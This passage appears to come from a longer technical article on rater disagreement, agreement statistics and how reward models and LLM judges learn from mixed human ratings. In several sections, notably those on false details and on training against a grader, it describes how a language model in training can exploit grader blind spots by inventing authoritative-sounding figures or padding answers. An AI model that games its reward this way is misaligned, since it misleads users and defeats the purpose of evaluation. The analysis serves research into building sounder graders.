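Judges also made mistakes in applying the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that all three stronger judges rejected. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. A criterion such as "explains that hydrogen bonds hold ice in an open lattice" can lead to the first mistake because it requires both the hydrogen bonds and the open lattice. Splitting it in two makes it easier to grade, but increases the reward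 for detail unless the rubric's author divides the original points between the halves.

The experiment doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline in quality. The judges that compared answers without rubrics were also language models and may have their own biases about length, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. They propose further experiments that change the weights and add criteria for specific errors. These would show more directly whether a better-balanced rubric can keep a model from padding its answers with false detail.

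## Measuring disagreement between raters and deciding what to keep

A good rubric reduces disagreement between raters but doesn't eliminate it. When grades for the same answer conflict, whoever collects them can resolve the conflict, average the grades, discard the answer or keep all the grades. Researchers testing search systems faced this choice in 1999, with answers only a few words long.

### Three assessors and the storming of the Bastille

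The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests for search systems. The eighth, TREC-8, included what NIST's *Proceedings* (1999) call the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. For each question, a system returned up to five short strings of text, ranked from best to worst. The system scored 1 if the first string was correct, 1/2 if the first correct string was ranked second, and so on. Three assessors judged every string.

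One question asked for the date of the storming of the Bastille. Some assessors accepted "July 14", others accepted "1789", and all accepted the full date. Both partial answers are true, so the assessors disagreed about how much of the date the asker needed. An answer key with levels would not easily have settled this, because the full date implies both partial answers but neither of those implies the other, so the three answers don't fit on a single scale from fine to coarse.

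*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) measured how often such disputes arose and whether they affected the results. The assessors disagreed about 6% of the strings. This rate is low because most strings were plainly wrong and easy to reject. A more revealing measure is overlap, the number of strings that all the assessors accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted. It averaged 0.641, so more than a third of the strings that anyone considered correct were disputed. In a set of 1,000 strings, these two figures would mean roughly 833 that everyone rejected, 107 that everyone accepted and 60 in dispute.

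These disputes had little effect on which systems came out ahead. Voorhees and Tice compared rankings of 41 runs (a run is one set of answers from a system). One kind of ranking used a single assessor's judgments, and the other used adjudicated judgments, in which somebody had settled the disagreements. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

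The mean correlation was 0.956, which means that about 18 of the 820 pairs formed by the 41 runs changed order. The runs' absolute scores did change, because a strict assessor lowers the scores of most runs and a lenient one raises them. NIST's *QA Judgments*, a slide about the test, lists the level of detail in names and dates as a source of disagreement but calls the comparisons between systems stable.

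Rankings stay stable only if an assessor's strictness affects all the systems about equally. If one system usually gives years and another usually gives full dates, an assessor who rejects "1789" will penalise only the first. The same problem arises when a developer compares ordinary decoding with a method that backs off to coarser answers, so the TREC-8 result is less reassuring for that comparison.

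The judgments are also hard to reuse. Voorhees and Tice point out that answers have no identifiers, unlike documents, whose identifiers let an old judgment apply when a new system finds the same document. If a later system answered "the summer of 1789", which no assessor has judged, somebody would have to decide again how much detail is enough.

### What raters of chatbot answers disagree about

Raters disagree more often when the answers are longer. Zhang and colleagues looked for diverging preferences in two collections of rated chatbot answers, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people rated each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a HelpSteer2 rater's scores for two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

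Raters disagreed, with at least one rater holding a strong preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These two percentages aren't directly comparable because the scales and the number of raters differed. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed the causes. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each collection. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below can add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out disputes over refusals, which mattered mainly in MultiPref.

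| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections. One example compares answers of 356 and 53 words to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. In an example of disagreement over complexity, someone who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asks for an explanation, and one answer brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Some pairs may involve both verbosity and complexity, so the share involving at least one is between 38% and 48% in MultiPref and 44% and 54% in HelpSteer2.

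These percentages cover only the diverging pairs. As a share of all pairs, disputes over verbosity make up about 15% of MultiPref and 11% of HelpSteer2. Disputes involving errors make up about 6% of each.

The coders agreed moderately well about the causes. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping sets. The samples were small, so a share of 24% could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

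The figures for errors are even less certain, because the coders inferred the causes without asking the raters. If a coder didn't know the density of ice, a dispute over answers A and C would look like a dispute over verbosity. But an answer can also contain an error that didn't affect the raters' choices. The table therefore supports the claim that differences in taste are common, but it is weaker evidence that missed errors are rare.

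### Why agreement of 0.89 and 0.27 can't be compared

The agreement figures for these collections range from 0.268 for MultiPref to 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. All of them use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O<sub>ij</sub>* is how often one rater gives score *i* and another gives score *j*, and *E<sub>ij</sub>* is how often that would happen by chance. A difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

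Much of the gap between 0.268 and 0.890 may come from filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and measured agreement only on the ratings that remained.

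Keeping only matching votes can inflate the agreement between raters. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three of them must choose the same answer, so keeping three matching votes for every pair produces perfect agreement, even though nobody has read the answers. Real ratings have more than two values, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on real ratings. Raters compared pairs of HelpSteer2's answers directly, on the same scale from −3 to 3. With the same raters and answers throughout, agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the widely split pairs. It rose to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero.

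| Collection | What the raters compared or scored | Filtering | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two answers, with ties allowed | None | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between separate helpfulness scores | Disputed pairs included | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two answers, with no ties | None | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two answers, with no ties | Three closest ratings kept, wide splits dropped | 0.843 |
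| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two answers, with no ties | As above, with near-ties also dropped | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two answers, with no ties | Three closest ratings kept, wide splits dropped | 0.890 |

Zhang and colleagues left the disagreements in when they calculated the first two figures, because they were studying disagreement. Comparing those figures with 0.890 therefore means comparing unfiltered collections with a filtered one. The fairest comparison for 0.890 is probably 0.843, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* also kept its near-ties in the analysis.

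Besides filtering its data, *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters of science and coding questions to have relevant degrees or work experience, and it excluded unsafe prompts, which caused many of the disputes over refusals in MultiPref. Its raters also gave strong preferences more often than the raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and strong preferences tend to raise kappa when raters agree on the direction. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes its high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but a single agreement figure can't show how much each contributed.

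A rater can give two answers the same helpfulness score and still prefer one of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this happened consistently in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. Differences between separate scores don't capture these preferences, so the 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and the 0.489 for direct comparisons of its answers don't measure quite the same thing.

### What to do with a disputed pair

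Suppose five raters compare two answers about ice. Answer A is coarse and true, while answer C gives the density of ice as 817 kg/m³ instead of 917. Three raters choose C. Two of them want to know the mechanism and missed the error, and the third noticed the error but considers it minor. The other two choose A, one because it is short and one because C contains a false figure. The person running the project sees only a three-to-two vote and can handle it in several ways.

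One option is to have an adjudicator settle disagreements, as TREC-8 did for its adjudicated rankings. An adjudicator can look up the density of ice and find that C is wrong, but they also need a rule for whether a true coarse answer beats a fuller one with a false figure. Without that rule, they only add a sixth opinion. Adjudication takes a skilled person's time and usually covers only the disputed pairs, so this pair would never have reached the adjudicator if all five raters had missed the error.

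Taking the majority takes less work, but here it records only that C is better, not that two people disagreed. Averaging preference strengths can give a different result. Under the NVIDIA method, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so a two-to-one vote becomes a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22% of pairs had an overall score of zero, and the researchers excluded them from training.

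Dropping disputed pairs can remove mistakes or concentrate them, depending on how good the raters are. Suppose three raters all like detail but would switch from C to A if they noticed the false figure. The table shows the results when each rater has a one-in-five or a four-in-five chance of noticing it.

| Chance that each rater notices | Majority chooses C | Raters split, so the pair is dropped | C wins among the pairs kept |
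|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 90% | 48% | 98% |
| 4 in 5 | 10% | 48% | 2% |

Dropping split votes removes most of the wrong labels when the raters are attentive. When they are inattentive, it removes most of the cases in which somebody noticed the error and keeps those in which nobody did, so almost all the remaining labels are wrong. The raters agree perfectly on the remaining labels in both cases, so the developer can't use agreement to tell whether the raters were attentive.

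Keeping the three closest ratings has a similar weakness. Suppose five raters compare B and C, which are identical except for the density. One knows the correct figure and rates B much better, at −3. The other four see no difference but have to choose, and three of them happen to pick C. The ratings are −3, −1, 1, 1 and 1. The filter keeps the three 1s and discards the −1 and the −3, which was the only informed rating. The recorded result is that C is slightly better, with no disagreement.

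A project can also keep every label, so that the pair enters the data as three votes for C and two for A. This preserves the minority's view, along with any mistakes, and lets others re-examine the data later. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected no new ratings and instead used individual ratings that the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams had kept but previously published only in combined form. Keeping each rater's written reason as well would make it easier to tell whether a rater voted against C because of its length or its density.

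The last option is to specify who the answer is for. The project could show raters the pair twice more, saying once that a twelve-year-old is asking and once that a chemistry student is. If the raters then agree within each version, they originally disagreed because they imagined different readers, and the project gets two clear labels instead of one unclear one. This requires a second round of ratings, and it doesn't address the error, because raters who don't notice the 817 may agree that C is ideal for the student.

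### Noise or information about users

The people who built these collections interpret disagreement between raters differently. Some treat it mainly as noise that clearer guidelines and better quality control can reduce. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *HelpSteer2*, which used about 1,000 raters. They worked with the company that managed the raters to clarify how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as unclear prompts. They added two raters when the first three differed widely, kept the three ratings closest to each other, and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. They then dropped responses whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points.

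| Property | Agreement at first | After the improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 before the final filter, but this doesn't isolate the effect of clearer guidelines, because the middle column also reflects the removal of outlying ratings and raters. The project discarded about half of its ratings. Removing raters who often disagree with the others gets rid of careless people, but it could also remove a chemist who keeps noticing errors the others miss.

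This approach has practical support. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, while the same base model trained on an earlier, less carefully checked NVIDIA collection scored 66.1%. The newer collection also had better answers and more varied prompts, so filtering alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that developers should keep every careless rating for the sake of diversity.

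Agreement on complexity and verbosity stayed lower than agreement on helpfulness. This may be because the final filter was based only on helpfulness, or because scores for complexity and verbosity varied much less from answer to answer. When most answers get similar scores, kappa can be low even if raters rarely differ by more than a point. The lower agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that instructions do little to change how much detail raters prefer.

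On the other view, disagreement is information about users. Voorhees and Tice (2000) argued after TREC-8 that assessors had "legitimate differences of opinion" even about short factual answers. They wrote that evaluations should accommodate these differences because the systems' eventual users will differ in the same way. A developer who makes all the assessors follow one rule for accepting or rejecting "1789" gets more consistent scores, but the systems' users won't all agree with the rule.

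Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chatbots. They found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and they object to treating minority votes as simple noise. They would keep the disagreements when studying or modelling what people want, but they recommend removing divisive items from general tests used to rank models by ability, where an automated judge would otherwise pick a winner on a question that divides people.

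Both camps accept that raters can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rating differences in HelpSteer2 came from individual preferences rather than misunderstandings, and they allowed ratings to differ by up to two points partly for that reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives two possible explanations for a wide split: the task was too subjective, or raters missed something important. But it drops the pair in either case, so readers can't tell from the final dataset which explanation was right.

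Asking the same people twice is one way to test whether a disagreement reflects stable preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course rate answers to 720 prompts. The raters scored each answer separately and, at another time, compared the answers in pairs. Two people rated each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

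Individual raters expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. Most of the inconsistencies involved "no preference" in one format, but in 12% of cases the rater chose opposite answers. The items that raters disagreed on most also differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean the same items.

Few items therefore divided people regardless of how the researchers asked. This counts against reading every split vote as evidence of two kinds of user. The disagreements weren't necessarily random, though, because the change of format may have led people to consider different things. The researchers would have had to repeat the same format as well to distinguish random disagreement from the effect of changing the format.

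Dropping the most disputed items, 10% to 13% of the total, raised agreement between raters (kappa) from 0.48 to 0.70 for separate scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. Raters' agreement with themselves across formats rose only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.56 on the simple choice between answers.

Some disagreements between raters come from careless votes or misread instructions. These give a developer no information about users, and better procedures can remove them. A disagreement over whether "1789" is a detailed enough answer is informative about users, and quality control can't determine which rater is right. The two kinds are hard to tell apart when the answers contain errors that some raters haven't noticed.

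### Showing raters the error and asking again

A project can check for missed errors by pointing them out and asking the same raters to choose again. In the Bastille example, telling the assessors that the full date was 14 July 1789 would change nothing, since they already knew it. If they still disagreed about "1789", the cause would have to be their standards. For ice answers A and C, the check could work like this:

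1. Each rater chooses between A and C and marks any words they believe are false.
2. Someone who has checked the facts adds a note that the density of ice is about 917, not 817, with a link to a reference table. The rater chooses between A and C again, without seeing anybody else's vote.
3. The rater chooses between A and B, which is C with the correct density.

The last step separates raters who chose A because of the error in C from those who chose it because they prefer short answers.

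| A or C at first | A or C after the note | A or B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | Wants detail and missed the error |
| C | C | B | Wants detail and considers the error minor |
| A | A | B | Wants detail but noticed the error |
| A | A | A | Prefers the less detailed answer |

The last pattern doesn't show whether a rater noticed the error, so the first step asks raters to mark false words. If a rater marked "817", they noticed it. A general checkbox for incorrect information wouldn't show whether they had noticed this particular error.

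Some people will change their minds without any new information, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters did, so the check needs a control group. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose C at first. Thirty of them see the note, and 21 switch to A. The other 30 see the same pair again without the note, and 4 switch. The note then accounts for about 17 switches in 30, or 57%. Across all 60 raters, this suggests that about 34 of the original votes for C depended on not knowing about the error.

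Raters who are shown an error may also infer that it ought to matter, and some may switch their votes to please the researchers. The control group could instead see a note about something trivial, such as a missing comma in C. If many of them switch too, pointing something out is itself influencing the votes. Raters might also accept an incorrect note, which is a reason to include the link to the reference table.

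A project couldn't afford to check the facts in every pair of answers and have raters vote again, but it could do this for a random sample. The sample should include pairs on which everyone agreed, because all the raters may have missed the same error. If many votes change, the project should have the facts checked before anyone rates the remaining answers. If few change, it can treat most of the disagreement as a matter of taste, keep both sides' labels, and ask the raters which reader they had in mind.

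## What reward models and automated judges learn from mixed ratings

A project trains a reward model on the ratings it keeps, and the reward model then scores answers. The scores depend on who gave the ratings as well as on the answers. Training a language model on these scores can make it almost always give the kind of answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred.

### The reward gap as log-odds

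Write σ(*d*) for the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, where *d* is A's reward minus B's. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, write out what training minimises, which is the average of −ln σ(chosen answer's reward − rejected answer's reward). If the developer keeps every label and a share *s* of the votes goes to A, the loss for this pair is

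$$L(d) = -s \ln \sigma(d) - (1-s) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this curve is σ(*d*) − *s*, so the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) = *s*. Solving for *d* gives

$$d = \ln \frac{s}{1-s}$$

The reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the vote share, and it depends on the mix of raters. Ice answers A and B are both true, but A is coarser. If 70% of lay raters and 20% of experts choose A, then in a pool of 80% lay raters and 20% experts, A gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of the votes.

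| Lay raters in the pool | Votes for A over B | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 80% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

The reward model scores the coarse answer higher when more than 60% of the raters are lay people, and the precise answer higher when fewer are. A developer who hires more crowd workers to save money could reverse that ranking without changing the instructions. The gap of +0.41 also represents neither group, since it is about half what the lay raters' votes alone would give, and the experts' votes alone would give a negative gap.

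Majority labels lose more information. If many people rate the pair and 60% choose A, the vote share in the formula becomes 1, and its log-odds are infinite. Training then keeps widening the gap until something stops it, such as the end of the run or similar pairs with the opposite label. Small panels reduce this effect because B's supporters sometimes form a majority by chance. Over many pairs like this one, panels of three would choose A about 65% of the time, and panels of 101 about 98%.

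Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every label. On new pairs where the raters agreed, the majority-label model gave its favoured answer an average winning probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the other model. On pairs that most raters had called ties, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58.

### When a false detail costs almost nothing

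The same arithmetic is more worrying when one answer is false. One example is a question on which lay raters are drawn to detail, such as why bridges have gaps in the road surface. Answer A is that the deck expands on hot days. Answer B adds that a 100-metre steel deck grows by about 3.6 cm when it warms by 30 °C. Answer C is identical to B but wrongly gives the figure as 6.3 cm.

Suppose one lay rater in five notices the error and chooses A, and a quarter of the others choose A because they like short answers. A then gets 40% of the lay votes. Suppose also that nine experts in ten notice the error and choose A, and a fifth of the rest choose A because it is short. A then gets 92% of the expert votes. In the pool that is 80% lay, A gets 50.4% of the votes and a reward only 0.016 higher than C's.

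When the same people compare A, which omits the figure, with B, which gives it correctly, only 24% choose A, so B's reward is 1.15 higher. A wrong figure lowers the reward by only 0.016. A model that doesn't know the figure therefore loses almost nothing by inventing one, and it can gain by guessing.

| Lay raters in the pool | Gain from a correct figure | Loss from a false figure | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
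|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.15 | 0.016 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.32 | 1.49 | 53% |

These figures assume that raters compare each detailed answer only with A. If they also compared B with C, those who missed the error would choose at random. Their votes would bring the rewards for B and C closer together and could raise C's reward above A's.

### Pairs that divide raters

In theory, a reward model that learns from every label should give similar rewards to two answers that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 new pairs from MultiPref and 500 from HelpSteer2. Even when the model had trained on every label, the gap between the two rewards was similar whether raters had disagreed or agreed about the pair. The theory describes pairs the model was trained on. For a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text, and three or four votes on each training pair may not be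 enough for it to learn this.

The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could identify diverging pairs, on which raters had strong and opposite preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed. Guessing scores 0.5. Reward models that output a single number scored between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than chance. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored lowest.

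A single number has a built-in limitation here. Raters who all find two answers equally good produce a gap of zero, and so do raters who split evenly between two answers they feel strongly about. Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model distinguishes these cases by predicting a range of rewards for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

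$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. During training, the researchers based it on the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the raters' votes.

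Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. The predicted votes still depend on the standard deviation of the difference.

| Predicted vote | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 5% | 17% |
| Tie | 90% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 5% | 17% |
| B much better | 0% | 23% |

The mean-variance model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices about as accurately as the single-number models. An earlier version, from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), treated the two rewards as independent and ignored ties and strength of preference. It scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted choices much less accurately. Zhang and colleagues also built a model that predicted how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5 and flagged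 answers likely to get both 1s and 5s. It reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, the best result.

An AUROC of 0.65 means that the model still puts about 35 of every 100 such comparisons in the wrong order. That may be good enough for choosing pairs for people to review again, but not for deleting pairs automatically. A wide spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. The mostly lay pool splits almost evenly between bridge answers A and C, so a perfect distributional model would mark the pair as divisive without indicating that C is false.

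### Automated judges on the same pairs

LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.8% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6% respectively, but the judge picked a winner for 65.0% of pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

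A judge can be right to name a winner even when raters disagree. If three of four raters choose B, a judge that chooses B has predicted the majority correctly. But adding up the verdicts creates a problem, because a win on a question that divides raters then counts as much as a win on one where they all agree.

The judge's scoring tendencies also affect models that ask how much detail the user wants. On prompts too vague to have a single reading, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. A model could lose marks in the same way if it replied to "Why does ice float?" by asking whether the answer was for a child or a chemistry student.

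### Length bias and its corrections

A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that the chosen answers in its training data tended to have. Length is one of the easiest to learn. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are overrepresented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. Longer answers often deserve to win because they cover more of the question. Length bias is the tendency to reward length even when the extra text adds nothing.

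Automated judges have had the same problem for years. In 2023, Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 judge conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Comparing these agreement rates is more informative than counting how often a judge picks the longer answer, because people in that dataset liked longer answers too.

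The bias toward longer answers is sometimes small. *PIKA* (2025), which builds training data for language models, had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, versus 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The chosen answers averaged only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, so length was not the main factor.

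Developers can correct for length by training on pairs of answers similar in length, subtracting points for long answers, or training one part of the reward model to absorb the effect of length and then discarding that part. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects an existing reward model while it is in use. The paper measures length in characters and also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

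Corrections for length bias can remove useful detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods, one that balances the lengths in the training data and one that separates length from quality inside the model. Both reduced the correlation between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. They also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

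*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a better target, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same, so that a wrong answer is never preferred just because it is wordy. The paper tests this on school mathematics questions because a correct solution can be short or long. Explanations are harder to test because longer ones usually contain more claims, which a reader may want.

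### Rewards for specific detail

Correcting for length doesn't necessarily remove a preference for specific detail. For example, the false figure in bridge answer C adds only a few words. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for "concreteness bias", a preference for answers with specific details, numbers and technical terms.

They started with pairs from *HelpSteer3-Preference* and had a language model add such details to the worse answer and remove them from the better one. They left out pairs where the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 362 pairs. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

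| Type of grader | Verdicts reversed by added detail | Verdicts reversed by added length |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges (11 tested) | 1.4% to 75.1% | 11.2% to 73.8% |
| Reward models (7 tested) | 7.8% to 38.2% | 12.5% to 38.2% |

The reward model most susceptible to added detail reversed 38.2% of its correct verdicts when detail was added and 31.8% when length was added. Correcting only for length would miss much of that model's problem. However, the test doesn't completely separate the two effects, because the more detailed answer could still be up to twice as long. Accuracy on the original pairs was also a poor guide to how susceptible a model was to bias. Two reward models each judged about 83% of those pairs correctly, but across all the biases tested, one reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other 11.4%.

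Zhou and colleagues distinguish error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, from bias, in which details unrelated to an answer's quality change a judge's verdict. The two are hard to separate in practice when the details are false, because a judge that can't check a number may take its presence as a sign of quality. Added detail affected general-purpose language models less than it affected models fine-tuned for judging, and the researchers suggest that broader knowledge helped.

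Reward models can also favour answers that are too vague. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, changing one feature at a time, and had three people judge each pair. It tested four reward models on 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on both technical jargon and vagueness, which the paper defines as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They chose the jargon or the vague claims more often than people did.

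Reward models can give too much reward to both a broad overview of exercise and a technical paragraph on "hemodynamic homeostasis", so they don't consistently favor detail. A vague answer may appear to cover more of the question, and it contains fewer claims that a rater could show to be false. *BiasScope* (2026) also lists both a specificity bias among LLM judges and a simplification bias, in which a simple explanation beats a more accurate complex one.

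The bias towards jargon seems to have grown during training. In a sample of the data behind all four reward models, when only one answer had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. By the log-odds formula, that rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.18. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon or vagueness. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but by only 3.4 for length. The added pairs slightly worsened the scoring of lists and flattery, where the models had been closer to human preferences or already too cautious.

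A developer can also write a rule about false details into an LLM judge's prompt. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes an instruction that an answer with any invented detail loses to one without such flaws, regardless of length. In its example, "cocoa beans" beats a long essay that names cocoa beans and coconut oil as the main ingredients of chocolate. The instruction also requires the judge to treat unsupported specifics as invented, so a judge with limited knowledge might reject a true figure.

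### Why training is riskier than ranking

A grader can rank finished systems well and still be unsafe to train against. The TREC-8 rankings barely changed when the assessor changed, but nobody had built those systems to exploit one assessor's mistakes. During training, a language model shifts towards the answers that score highest, including any that do so because the grader made a mistake.

Developers usually limit this shift with a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by

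$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives ice answers A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The mostly lay pool gave A 60% of the votes, so a model trained on its votes gives A about 58 times as often as B. The mostly expert pool gave A 30%, so a model trained on its votes gives B about 4,800 times as often as A. Even when every label is kept and the minority's votes count toward the reward, the trained model almost never gives the answer the minority preferred.

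During training, the model can also find answers that no rater has compared. Bridge answer C nearly tied with A, so false figures would seem to earn no advantage if only these two answers were tested. But the model can try thousands of versions of C, varying the wording and the false figures. If one version sounded authoritative enough to earn the reward expected when 55% of raters prefer an answer to A, the same penalty would allow the model to give it about seven times as often as A. A weak correlation between length and reward is also less reassuring because the model can move far beyond the lengths in the original comparisons.

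*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for training the language model Qwen3-8B. The first was an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The second, VeriScore, was the share of an answer's claims that reference documents supported. The third was 1 if a checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted the documents, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of false claims in long answers and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test in which an LLM judge compares answers.

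| Reward | False claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Judge's overall rating | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Training on the judge's rating increased the share of false claims but hardly changed the AlpacaEval score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem. In one example, correcting a false claim raised the judge's rating by just 0.1. The share-of-claims reward greatly reduced false claims but moved the model towards trivially true general statements or true facts that nobody had asked for.

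With the all-or-nothing reward, the model kept most of its correct detail. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward gives no credit for detail, since a correct sentence and a correct page both score 1. The penalty for departing from the original model seems to have preserved this detail. When the researchers weakened that penalty too much, the model gave short, uninformative answers.

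Developers can reward detail directly, though this creates other openings. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the reward for an answer with *F* supported claims out of *T* is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, q$$

Here *q* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on additional facts, and μ is the weight on relevance and general quality. The researchers trained a small Llama model with different values of λ and μ and averaged the results over six tests.

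| What the reward included | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and number of facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
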